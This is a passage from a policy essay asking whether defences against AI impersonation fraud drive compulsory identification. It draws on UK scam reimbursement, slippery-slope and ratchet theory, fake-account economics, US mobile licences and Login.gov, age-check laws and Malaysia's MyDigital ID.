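Britain has tried to change the banks' incentives. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each paying half. Charging the recipient's bank is the more unusual part of the rule, because that bank now loses money when it fails to notice a mule account.

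Frontier Economics estimates that in the rule's first year, the value of scams sent over Faster Payments, Britain's main instant-payment system, was 21 percent, or £73 million, lower than in 2023. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23 percent. Frontier takes this pattern as a sign that the new incentives worked. Some of it would have appeared anyway, since firms with exceptionally bad figures tend to improve.

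The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group. Scammers also seem to have moved some of their business elsewhere. Consumers' losses on payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, an increase about half the size of the estimated fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing before the rule, and Frontier's overall estimate already includes many of them.

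UK Finance reports that APP losses rose 19 percent in 2025. This is compatible with Frontier's result, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the payment took place. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 total probably date from before the rule. Because of this delay, nobody yet knows whether the rule has reduced investment scams.

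The banks achieved the reduction by monitoring incoming payments more closely, holding suspicious ones and giving customers clearer warnings. Frontier found that the extra inconvenience came mainly from these measures, not from checks on new customers. So the reduction did not depend on identifying more people, which matters for premise 2. But the banks already knew the name behind every account, and close monitoring of payments is a form of surveillance.

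The PSR (2026) sees no sign that customers are significantly less cautious now that banks must reimburse scam victims, and reports that victims got back 88 percent of eligible losses, £316 million, in the first 18 months. However, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule in a January 2025 survey, so people may become less careful as more of them learn about it. The rule also excludes larger companies, which is one reason victims of fake-executive scams recovered only 20 percent of their losses in 2025.

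UK Finance objects that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud" and wants technology and phone companies to share the cost, since 66 percent of APP cases begin online. The banks have a point, though they would benefit from the change, because a social network that hosts a fake suitor currently loses nothing when the scam succeeds. The regulator planned to consult on changes to the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

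### Signed calls, signed media and labelled machines

Caller authentication makes phone companies vouch for phone numbers. In the American system, the caller's company attaches a digital signature indicating how confident it is that the caller may use the displayed number. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but it doesn't stop a scammer from using his own number. The call to Del Mastro came from a number she didn't know.

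Phone companies can also block suspicious calls. Norwegian operators launched a joint "digital shield" to do this in November 2024. *Norske bankers bekjempelse av svindel* (2026), from the banks' association Finans Norge, lists it among the measures that have helped to stop fraud. The association adds that Norway's BankID app, which more customers now use, may have helped because it shows them more clearly what they are about to approve. Finans Norge reports that total losses fell in the first half of 2025 even though attempts increased. Scammers still took NOK 438 million in the first half of 2026, according to Klar Tale's *Svindlere tok 438 millioner kroner på et halvt år* (2026). Even Øyvind Westby Brekke, who heads the identification company behind Norway's BankID, argues in Digi.no's *BankID* (2026) that no single measure can defeat fraud.

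Signed media carry a cryptographic record of the camera or program that made them and of later edits. A news organisation can use this record to prove that footage is its own. But the record often disappears when people share a file, and most genuine recordings have never had one, so a missing record is little evidence that a recording is fake. The record also does not help someone listening to a voice on an ordinary phone call.

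The remaining option is to label AI rather than identify people. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act were due to start in August 2026, according to Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*. Labels help when an honest use of AI might mislead someone by accident, but swindlers will leave them off.

AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, could instead carry their own credentials, which would let websites identify each agent and whoever is responsible for it. Otsuka and colleagues found that no existing standard covers an agent's whole lifecycle, including what happens when one agent passes a task to another. In a survey they cite, only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having separate identities. Many of the rest let agents share access keys or use a human's login.

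Even with a complete standard, a website could not tell an unlabelled agent from a human visitor unless the human could prove they were human. An agent has no legal standing, so Otsuka and colleagues want its credentials to lead back to the person or organisation that authorised it. If a shopping agent has to show a credential naming its owner at every site it visits, labelling the agent will also identify the person.

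## How optional identification becomes compulsory

A website that demands an AI agent's credentials could still let human visitors browse anonymously. Many identity checks start with an alternative like this. The third premise is that these alternatives tend to disappear until refusing to identify oneself is impractical, and the fourth is that they seldom return. Legal scholars and economists have described several processes that could have this result. Some require legislation, but one can happen simply because a business is trying to avoid losses.

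### Crises that leave powers behind

The economist Robert Higgs gave the ratchet its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes its five stages: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Retrenchment is only partial, so the government ends up larger than it would have been without the crisis. In a shorter account, *Government Growth*, Higgs explains that wartime powers survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. He also explains that people who have lived under an active government come to favour one.

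An identity ratchet might begin with a wave of fraud. Legislators would require phone companies to record their customers' names, the companies would build databases, and the fraud would subside. Some of the checks might lapse, but the databases and the habit of asking for identification would remain, and the response to the next emergency would build on them.

AI fraud fits this pattern less neatly than war does. A war ends on a known date, so anyone can see which wartime powers remain in force afterward. Fraud may never end, so if identity checks are still in place after twenty years, their defenders can argue, perhaps correctly, that the threat remains.

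Higgs also distinguishes the size of a government from its scope (how many matters it tries to influence) and its power to coerce. Because companies do most of the checking, identity requirements can greatly increase a government's scope and power while adding little to its spending, the usual measure in debates about the ratchet.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that governments would mostly have grown even without wars. Econlib (2014) quotes his example of Sweden, which avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s but still has one of the largest governments in the developed world. The economist Bryan Caplan replies there that Sweden had a crisis even though it didn't fight. During the Second World War, its government's share of the economy rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answers that Sweden's long-run trend didn't change.

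Figures in Higgs's own article show that government spending in Britain rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of GDP between 1913 and 1920, while in neutral Sweden it rose only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent. By 1996, however, Sweden had reached 64.1 percent and Britain 43 percent. War explains Britain's early increase much better than it explains the two countries' spending in 1996. Similarly, identity checks that multiply after a wave of AI fraud might have come a few years later even without it.

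### How one law makes another more likely

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, examines the individual steps by which one decision leads to another. Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which you might like, makes others materially more likely to bring about decision B, which you oppose. Being able to draw a sensible line between A and B doesn't protect you, because other people will decide whether to respect it.

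One of his examples concerns street cameras. Suppose that 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want plain cameras, and 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives, and that three in ten of those who like some kind of camera think cameras cost too much. A proposal to install the full system at once would get only 42 percent of the vote. Plain cameras would get 56 percent, because people who want the full system would vote for them too. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition wins with 60 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The voters who wanted only plain cameras end up with face recognition because they helped pass the first proposal.

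A register of phone customers could have the same effect. Legislators who would never pay for a database of social-media users might find it cheap to require a registered phone number for every account. Volokh cites U.S. Social Security numbers, which officials introduced with the assurance that they wouldn't serve as national ID numbers. Once the government had paid for the numbering system, it was tempting to use the numbers for many other purposes.

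A law that people evade can also create demand for a stricter one. Volokh imagines voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but who, once it is banned, prefer harsh enforcement to a law that everyone ignores. In his example, any change needs 55 percent of the vote. A harsh ban would fail at first, with 50 percent, but a mild ban passes with 60 percent, and harsh enforcement then also passes with 60 percent. Repeal would then fail, because only the 50 percent of voters who prefer legal marijuana to the harsh ban would support it.

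Vietnam introduced face scans for a similar reason. Gangs were using other people's accounts to evade the banks' existing identity checks. But Vietnam is a one-party state, so the pressure came from officials rather than swing voters.

Existing rules can also change what people think is reasonable. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people may infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on those reasons. The FCC's use of bank rules as a model for phone companies invites this inference. A requirement can also leave fewer people to oppose the next one. If registration puts people off burner phones, fewer voters will have a personal reason to defend them.

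Volokh doesn't think every mechanism applies in every case. He finds only two fairly plausible as ways for gun registration to lead to confiscation: a register makes confiscation cheaper, and it may give police legal grounds to search owners' homes. He adds that registration might instead energise gun-rights groups and make further controls harder to pass.

He also suggests how to take step A without making B more likely. A constitutional right can block B, or a city can buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. For identity checks, the equivalent would be a credential that leaves no usable record of where its holder has shown it.

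### New uses for old records

An organisation that holds identity records can also find new uses for them without any new law. People usually call this function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. Koops, a Dutch professor of regulation and technology, defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". In other words, the system starts doing a different kind of thing, but the change looks like more of the same. According to the summary of his talk in Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, this failure to acknowledge the change is part of what separates function creep from innovation.

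If a bar scans driving licences to check customers' ages, and then starts keeping the scans to see who comes in and how often, that is function creep. An age check has become a record of where people drink, although customers at the door see the same scanner. Buying a faster scanner would not be function creep. The FCC's idea of using phone customers' records in espionage cases would also be a large change of purpose, but the commission raised it in a public consultation, which counts against calling it function creep in Koops's sense and gives opponents a chance to object before it happens.

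Others disagree about how inevitable such changes are. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, regards function creep as the normal way algorithmic systems operate and criticises the habit of treating it as an exception. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, question the view that surveillance technologies spread automatically, and point to research that attributes creep to creative users. If they are right, an identity system acquires a new use only when someone thinks of one and nobody stops them. The third premise would then be less certain, because much would depend on who has the power to refuse new uses.

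### When unverified customers stop paying their way

A business can make identification compulsory even if no law changes and nobody reuses old data. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains how with a standard example from economics. A buyer can't open a crate of oranges before paying for it, and knows only that it holds at most 100. Sellers may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because the buyer would otherwise assume there were fewer. A silent seller can then have at most 99, so a seller with 99 will speak up too. The same reasoning applies all the way down to the seller with a single orange, so every seller discloses the number even though no rule requires it.

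Peppet fears that personal information will unravel in the same way. A discount for drivers who accept a monitor in their car can become a penalty for those who refuse, once insurers assume anyone who refuses has something to hide. Jeff Carter, an executive at a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, expected this to happen there: "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help."

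Fake accounts can remove the option of staying unverified in an even simpler way. Suppose an online service gains 1 from each real user and loses 2 to each fake account through spam, refunds and staff time. It has 1,000 real users and 250 fakes, and can't tell them apart. If it admits everyone, it gains 1,000 and loses 500, for a net gain of 500.

The service then offers an optional check that only real people can pass. If 600 people take it, the other 400 remain unverified, along with all 250 fakes. Serving the unverified users brings in 400 and costs 500, a net loss of 100. The service is better off if it stops serving them, so the 400 must verify or leave.

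In general, with the gain from each person set at 1, keeping the pool open pays only if

unverified people > loss per fake × number of fakes.

In the example, the right-hand side is 500, so the pool becomes unprofitable once more than half of the 1,000 users have verified themselves. Those users may have wanted only a badge on their profile, but their choices in effect determine the outcome for everyone else.

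The table shows what happens to the same 400 unverified people when other things change.

| Situation | Fakes that get in | Loss per fake | Unverified people needed to break even | Result of serving the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 250 | 2 | 500 | Loses 100 |
| A filter blocks 100 fakes | 150 | 2 | 300 | Gains 100 |
| AI doubles the number of fakes, and the filter blocks the same share | 300 | 2 | 600 | Loses 200 |
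| The filter blocks 100 fakes, but the service must compensate victims | 150 | 3 | 450 | Loses 50 |
| No filter, but limits on unverified accounts halve the damage | 250 | 1 | 250 | Gains 150 |

A filter that cuts the fakes to 150 without identifying anyone lets the service keep accepting unverified users. But AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, which pushes their number up. If more than 500 got in, the service would lose money on unverified users even before anyone had taken the check, and it would do better to require the check from the start. AI can also improve the filter, so the outcome depends on whether the fakes multiply faster than the filter improves.

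Peppet describes several things that can stop unraveling, including the cost of disclosure, social norms and the difficulty of interpreting silence. Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings consistently had them and fattier ones didn't, but shoppers who saw no label couldn't tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. A user's failure to verify is also hard to interpret, since the account may belong to a bot, a refugee without papers or a person who hates filling in forms. But that ambiguity wouldn't protect unverified users, because a service that loses money on them as a group has reason to require verification from all of them, even if it suspects no one in particular.

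Banning services from asking for identification may not help either. Peppet notes that rules against asking for information rarely prevent unraveling, because people who benefit from disclosing it will volunteer it. A stronger law could require services to accept unverified users, but the service in the example would lose 100 by complying.

### Why the model doesn't require names

In this model, the service loses money on fake accounts. It therefore needs evidence that a person is behind each account and that the same person isn't behind a thousand others, but it doesn't need anyone's name.

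Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. Their players meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When players can't change their names, everyone can safely cooperate with strangers, because other players will retaliate against a cheater in the next round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can escape retaliation by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, a large community can't do much better than to treat all newcomers badly until they have earned some trust.

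Forcing everyone to use their real name would solve this problem, but Friedman and Resnick consider it neither practical nor desirable in many settings, such as support forums for people with AIDS. They propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, not linked to their legal identity. A cheat couldn't then return under a new name, and nobody would need to know who they were. They also consider entry fees, but these would exclude some honest people who gain little from taking part.

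Bots can therefore explain why a website requires some kind of check, but not why it asks for a passport. It may ask for one because a passport is the only convenient proof available, because the law requires a name, or because names are valuable for other purposes.

### Liability, vendors and closed counters

If a company must pay for fraud on its service, each fake account costs it more. In the table, compensation closes a pool that the filter had kept open. A company that can avoid blame by checking its customers has a reason to check them even if it catches nobody. The FCC's possible shield for phone companies that check customers effectively with AI could work in much the same way. But liability doesn't always lead to more identification, as the British banks' response to the reimbursement rule showed.

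Past spending adds to the pressure because a government that has already issued millions of identity cards can add another use for them at little expense. The money already spent is not itself a reason to do so, since no later decision can recover it. Volokh observes that political leaders may also prefer to call for stronger enforcement of a failing policy rather than admit that it was a mistake.

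Companies that sell identity checks gain when more places require them, so their forecasts that everyone will join are partly sales talk. Carter, for example, predicted the success of scanners that his own company was selling. But such forecasts can help bring about what they predict if they persuade shops and offices that nearly all their customers will soon have the credential.

Alternatives can also disappear because they cost too much to maintain. Volokh points out in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that a middle position may be untenable simply because it is burdensome to administer. An offline service for people without a digital identity may well be such a position. Suppose a counter costs $10,000 a month to staff. At 1,000 visits a month, each visit costs $10. At 100 visits, each costs $100, and a manager under pressure to save money will probably want to close the counter.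 A digital identity can therefore become compulsory without anyone planning it, and the people still using the counter are likely to include those who would find it hardest to switch.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Slippery-slope reasoning can be used against almost any policy. Volokh's own example is the police. Creating a police department may lead to arming it, and some countries have become police states, but few people would conclude that a city should have no police. Critics of such reasoning also say that a democracy able to stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh replies that the majority may still be able to stop but no longer want to, like the voters in his camera example once the city has paid for the cameras.

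Volokh's argument is weaker on evidence. He says he would have liked to include historical case studies, but that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after registration, but he concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause this. His mechanisms show how identity checks could spread, but give little indication of how often this happens.

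The reasons people give for a first step may indicate how far it will lead. Policies usually need a justification, as Rizzo and Whitman (2003) note in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, and some justifications support many more policies than others. The principle that nobody should have a thousand accounts justifies only a limit of one account per person, whereas the principle that people behave better when the authorities know who they are justifies identification for phones, forums and cash, with no obvious limit.

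Wide adoption may also mean that people find an identity system useful. Most people in rich countries have a bank card, mainly because it is convenient. In the pooling example, if the remaining 400 people can verify themselves with little trouble, closing the pool could be good for the service and all its real users. The service's gain would rise from 500 to 1,000, and its users would no longer receive spam from the 250 fakes.

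If 350 of the 400 take the check and the other 50 leave because they can't or won't verify themselves, the service can truthfully report that all its users are verified. That figure excludes the 50 because they are no longer users.

### Telling a ratchet from ordinary adoption

The share of people who hold an identity therefore can't settle whether they joined freely. The following signs would be more informative.

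| What to look for | Ordinary adoption | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | Stays low for many years | Rises as alternatives become slower, dearer or unavailable |
| Timing | Most people join while good alternatives exist | Most people join after a deadline or after the alternatives close |
| Response to evidence | Requirements shrink when fraud falls or the checks prove useless | Requirements stay or grow regardless |
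| New uses | Officials propose them openly, and opponents defeat some | Uses accumulate without an open decision |
| Information required | Falls when less revealing checks become available | Services still demand names where proof of age or personhood would do |
| Places without a fraud crisis | Identification spreads there at a similar pace | It spreads much faster where there was a crisis, and doesn't recede afterwards |

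Several of these signs are ambiguous on their own. A deadline may hurry people who would have joined anyway, and a requirement that stays in place after fraud falls may be the reason it fell. The comparison between places addresses Cowen's objection, but it requires otherwise similar countries, which are hard to find.

Only a scheme that began as optional can show that optional identification becomes compulsory. This excludes real-name rules that were compulsory from the first day, though they may be oppressive. India's Aadhaar is a better test because enrolment was officially voluntary at the start. The EU's wallet is voluntary by law, but it is too new to show how much refusing it will disadvantage people after ten years.

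The difficulty of living without the official identity is probably the most useful sign that it is becoming compulsory, and researchers could measure it directly. They could send two people, one with the identity and one without, to buy a SIM card, open a bank account, rent a flat and see a doctor, and record the time, the expense and the number of refusals. Repeating this every year would show whether the alternatives were disappearing.

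## Whether AI fraud is what drives new identity requirements

If AI fraud affects identification the way war affected government spending in Higgs's history, officials who introduced identity checks in the past few years should have had AI fraud in mind. Their own documents are the best evidence of whether they did. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but they have little reason to hide this one, because deepfakes frighten voters. A government that wanted more identification and could plausibly blame AI would probably do so.

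AI fraud could play three roles in a new identity requirement. It is the original cause if nobody would have introduced the requirement without it. It is an accelerator if officials already wanted the requirement but acted sooner or went further because of the fraud. It is a later justification if the plan stayed the same and only the explanation changed. A later justification can be sincere, since someone who has wanted digital identity for years may believe that deepfakes strengthen the case. Dates help separate these roles, because AI fraud can't be the original cause of a plan that officials made before cheap voice cloning and capable chatbots reached the public around 2022.

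### The reasons officials give

The table sorts requirements and proposals by the main reason officials have given for them.

| Main stated reason | Measure | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and money laundering | US rules on bank customers, from 2002 | Banks must verify the identity of new customers |
| Child protection | Australia's under-16 rule, Britain's Online Safety Act, laws in about half of US states | Websites must check or estimate users' ages |
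| Illegal work | Britain's 2025 plan for a digital ID | Employees would have had to use it to prove their right to work |
| Theft of public benefits | Identity checks on US government websites | Claimants must prove who they are |
| Phone and online fraud of all kinds | China's 2022 anti-fraud law, South Korea's plan for face checks on phone customers, the FCC's proposal | Phone companies must identify customers |
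| Convenience and lower costs | Login.gov as the single sign-on for US federal websites | Agencies must offer it to the public |
| AI fraud, alongside other reasons | NIST's guidance on mobile driving licences, a bill in Congress (H.R. 7270) | Nobody: the guidance is voluntary and the bill offers grants |

Compulsory identification rules are mostly justified by concerns that predate AI fraud, and the measures that most clearly name AI do not require anyone to identify themselves. Some officials who write "fraud" may be thinking partly of AI. But if a rule would make equal sense against a scammer with an ordinary telephone, its adoption is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

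### Mobile driving licences

A mobile driving licence is a phone-app version of a state driving licence. When a bank asks for it online, the customer approves the request, and the phone sends the details with the state's cryptographic signature, which the bank checks. A forger can't copy this signature, just as they can't copy the signed data on a card's chip.

The clearest official statement that AI makes such credentials necessary is in *Digital Identities—Mobile Driver's License (mDL)*, a draft NIST guide for banks by Choong, Fisher and colleagues (2026). They argue that uploading a photo of a licence no longer protects well enough against current threats, "especially those posed by generative AI", such as AI-made licence images and deepfaked selfies. Fisher also says that generative AI has overtaken some biometric tools less than ten years old, according to Biometric Update's *NIST shifts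 focus from mobile drivers license technology to adoption*.

Much of the guide's case for mobile licences has nothing to do with AI, and they would be an improvement on photos of licences even if deepfakes didn't exist. Holograms and microprint work when someone holds the card but offer much less assurance in a photo. The answers to security questions are often in public records. Choong and colleagues also mention recent progress on technical standards, less typing for customers, and the option to share only some of the licence's details.

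The U.S. Treasury (2026) told Congress in a March report that criminals have opened bank accounts with false identities that investigators suspect AI helped to produce, and have used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. The department calls new technology against identity fraud "an urgent need". But its main supporting figure is from 2021, before most people had heard of generative AI. That year, about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed by banks and other firms, or 42 percent, were related to identity. They involved $212 billion in suspicious transactions, which is not a measure of losses. Choong and colleagues give a figure of up to $394 billion for 2023. AI may explain part of the increase, but neither source includes an estimate of how much.

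The duty to identify bank customers is older still. It comes from the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks. AI has made one common way of fulfilling that duty less reliable, so here the record supports calling it an accelerator, though perhaps not a very powerful one. On September 8, bank regulators and FinCEN (2026), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, told banks that they may accept mobile licences but don't have to. The agencies didn't mention AI or change the existing rules.

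NIST's wider identity guidelines have a similar history. According to FedScoop, NIST published the first draft of the current revision in 2022 and the final version in August 2025, after thousands of comments. The final version includes guidance on deepfakes, so AI affected what NIST wrote, but three years of drafting doesn't suggest that the agency panicked. In November 2026, NIST widened its draft guidance on mobile licences from banks to all organisations. The announcement, *Updated Draft Guidelines* (NIST, 2026), mentions identity fraud but not AI, and NIST is accepting comments until December 20. Five of the ten largest American banks took part in the project, but NIST (2026) acknowledged on the day of the announcement that people still have few ways to use the licences.

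### The bill in Congress

Representatives Pete Sessions, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act in January 2026. It would give states money to develop digital driving licences. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Propose Federal Grants to Boost Secure Digital IDs* (2026) describes the bill as a response to identity fraud and AI deepfakes, and the bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, lists protection against deepfakes among the uses of the money.

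The press release from Sessions' office, *Congressman Pete Sessions Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Combat Identity Fraud and Theft* (2026), emphasises other threats. It opens with organised criminals and hostile states, then cites data breaches that affected more than 353 million people in 2023. That figure exceeds the population of the United States, so it probably counts many people more than once. Foster had already proposed grants for secure state identity systems in a September 2020 bill. Deepfakes therefore look mainly like a later justification for this bill, though they may improve its chances of passing.

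The *Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act of 2026* (congress.wiki, 2026) would bar states from requiring people to use digital credentials and from using its grants to stop issuing physical ones. States would also have to spend at least 10 percent of the grant money helping people get physical ID or verification services. But these limits apply only to states, so a website that loses money on unverified users would still have a reason to require verification.

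### One login for the federal government

People use Login.gov to sign in to American government websites. It has more than 180 million accounts, though some people have several, and serves 54 agencies and states, according to its *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026). On August 31, 2026, the White House budget office told federal agencies to make it the "universal sign-on" for public services. Agencies have one year to add it to the most heavily used services and two years for the rest, unless an agency's head certifies that the agency can't comply.

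In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, the office's director, Vought (2026), complains that people need several accounts to deal with the government and that agencies pay repeatedly to verify the same person. He gives fraud as a further reason but doesn't mention AI. GSA, which runs Login.gov, also stresses simplicity and less duplication, along with stronger measures against fraud. Congress had already ordered agencies to adopt a single sign-on in a 2015 cybersecurity law, which Vought cites as the basis for his instructions, so AI fraud can't have been the original cause. Nothing in the memo suggests that AI fraud sped up the change either.

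Signing in is authentication, and only some services also require identification. Vought tells agencies to consider the burden on users before requiring identity checks and to avoid checks that the risk doesn't justify. But he also tells them to phase out login systems other than Login.gov, except where it can't serve some users or where switching would burden many people. He describes help by phone, in person or on paper as more costly and often less secure. A manager who accepts that view has a reason to close a staffed counter even if no one has ever used a deepfake against the agency.

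Login.gov's decision to accept mobile driving licences shows how easily AI can become the explanation for an existing plan. *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) connects the change with deepfakes. *New ID type* (2026), Login.gov's July newsletter to partner agencies, says that people will no longer have to photograph a document or type in an address, and will be able to see what they are sharing. A year earlier, Login.gov's head of engineering, Luigi Ray-Montañez, had given ease of use and fraud prevention as the reasons, according to FedScoop's *Login.gov looks to accept mobile driver's licenses in 'near future'*. Fraud prevention may well have included stopping deepfakes, but Login.gov had other good reasons for the change.

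Much of the fraud that worries the government depends on stolen data. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026), testimony by Congress's audit office, describes thieves who use personal details from cyberattacks to redirect Social Security payments or open credit accounts. The government launched Login.gov in 2017 and in 2021 set aside about $187 million to improve it. Kimery's *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (2026) also cites mass data breaches alongside AI fraud. A thief with someone's Social Security number may not need a deepfake, and an agency that stops trusting such numbers will want better identification regardless of AI fraud.

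At the July hearing where GAO testified, the subcommittee's main concern was theft of taxpayer-funded benefits, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2026). Another witness, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, warned in *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape* (2026) that a badly designed digital ID system would be "a disaster for individual freedom" and that the states are getting mobile licences wrong. His objection would apply equally if legislators wanted the licences only for convenience.

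### Age checks

Child protection has probably made more people prove something about themselves online than AI fraud has. Since December 2025, large social networks in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to run strict age checks since July 2025. *UK social media restrictions to take effect March 2027* (McConvey, 2026) reports that further British rules will introduce age-based access, curfews and limits on features. In the United States, Louisiana began requiring age checks for pornography sites in January 2023. About half the states have since passed similar laws, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025.

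AI impersonation did not originally prompt these laws. Britain first legislated for age checks on pornography in 2017, although the government dropped the scheme two years later. Legislators have mostly worried about what children see and who contacts them.

The laws affect adults because a site can't identify children without checking or estimating everyone's age. How many adults must show documents depends on the method. Suppose a social network has 10 million users, 1 million of them under 16. If it demands a document from everybody, 9 million people must show one so that it can exclude the other million. If it uses software to estimate ages from faces and asks for documents only from users who look under 20, the number may be much lower. If 15 percent of the older users look that young, 1.35 million of them need documents. The network could reduce the number further by exempting people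 whose accounts are more than 16 years old.

The laws allow these alternatives. Platforms in Australia are not allowed to make official ID the only way to prove one's age. The British regulator accepts age estimates based on a person's face, credit cards, and checks through a bank or mobile operator, as well as identity documents. The EU has developed an app that lets people prove their age without giving their name. The British curfews and feature limits could require more detailed age checks, since a site may need to know a user's age group, not just whether the user is over 16.

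AI could still speed up new identity requirements. Facial age estimation, which itself uses AI, spares many adults from showing documents. If children can fool it with generated faces, regulators may decide to accept only documents or signed credentials. But children may not need generated faces. In July 2025, British users got past the face check on Discord, a chat service, using a video game character.

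### Platforms and AI companies

AI is most likely to be the original cause of new identity requirements on private platforms. In spring 2025, it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to test how persuasive they were. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, responded that the site would use outside services to check that users were human. He said laws in some places would also require it to check that users were adults, but that Reddit didn't want to know anyone's name.

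In 2025, the dating app Tinder began requiring new users in California to take a video selfie. It compares the selfie with the user's profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. Fake profiles were a problem on dating sites long before generative AI, so AI more plausibly hastened this requirement than caused it. The check establishes that a real person matches the photos, but someone with a database of named faces can also use the person's face to find their name.

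Both companies wanted to know that each account had a real person behind it, as expected under the model of fake accounts. AI companies have sometimes asked for more. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring developers to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models. It said it was worried about misuse, which could include impersonation but also much else. The company also said that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and that adults might have to show ID in some cases. It introduced this policy to protect teenagers, after parents had blamed the chatbot for their son's suicide. AI is a reason for ID checks here, but because of the dangers of talking to a chatbot rather than its ability to pass for a person.

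### Malaysia's MyDigital ID

MyDigital ID lets Malaysians prove their identity online and sign in to government and private services. It is officially voluntary, but Liang (2026) reports in *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* that it is becoming essential to more services while technical problems test public trust. If a service accepts no other login, people who decline the app can't use the service, and a fault in the app can shut out everyone else.

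Malaysians have had to carry identity cards since 1948, when the British colonial government introduced them during a communist insurgency, so nearly everyone held an official identity before the app existed. More online activities now require that identity, and the digital version has become harder to refuse. This partly supports premise 3, but showing that the digital version is compulsory in practice would take evidence about the remaining alternatives.

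AI fraud seems to have contributed little to Malaysia's MyDigital ID. The government has presented the app mainly as a secure way to use many services with one login. Child protection has added another use. In late 2025, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said that social networks should check users' ages with official documents, including MyDigital ID. The system could therefore become hard to avoid through separate decisions made for different reasons.

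### What would have happened without AI

Without AI fraud, Americans would probably still have Login.gov and mobile licences, and children in Australia would still face age checks. But Reddit would have had less reason to ask whether its users were human, and banks would have felt safer accepting photographs of documents. NIST would have had a weaker argument for replacing those photographs, although stolen data would still have been one reason to do so.

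AI may matter more than this comparison suggests, because the same credential can serve several purposes. A state may issue mobile licences for convenience, and an age-check law may then give websites a reason to accept them. Once most customers have one, a bank worried about deepfakes can easily require it. As with Volokh's street cameras, each step makes the next one easier, and AI fraud might prompt the last step even though it played no part in the earlier ones.

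This weakens the claim that defending against AI impersonation drives societies toward universal identification. It gives little comfort to people who fear that result, because age-check laws would remain even if deepfakes could be detected perfectly. The case that AI strongly accelerates the trend would be stronger if American bank regulators stopped accepting photographed documents and cited deepfakes as the reason, but so far they have only allowed an alternative to them.

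## India's Aadhaar

American banks may accept mobile driving licences, but customers don't need one to open an account. Aadhaar, India's national digital identity, was also voluntary when the government issued the first number in September 2010. Its main aim was to get welfare to the right people. By late 2026, most Indians needed the number to file a tax return, and households needed it to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price. India holds competitive elections, and its Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled against the government over Aadhaar, so the case tests whether optional identification becomes compulsory even where opponents can fight it in court.

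### How an Aadhaar check works

An Aadhaar number has 12 digits. To get one, a resident of India gives a name, date of birth, sex and address, and an operator photographs the person's face and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs the system, compares these biometrics with everyone else's in a central database so that nobody can get two numbers. It has issued more than 1.4 billion numbers, according to The Paypers' *India expands Aadhaar digital identity system amid privacy concerns*, though some holders have since died.

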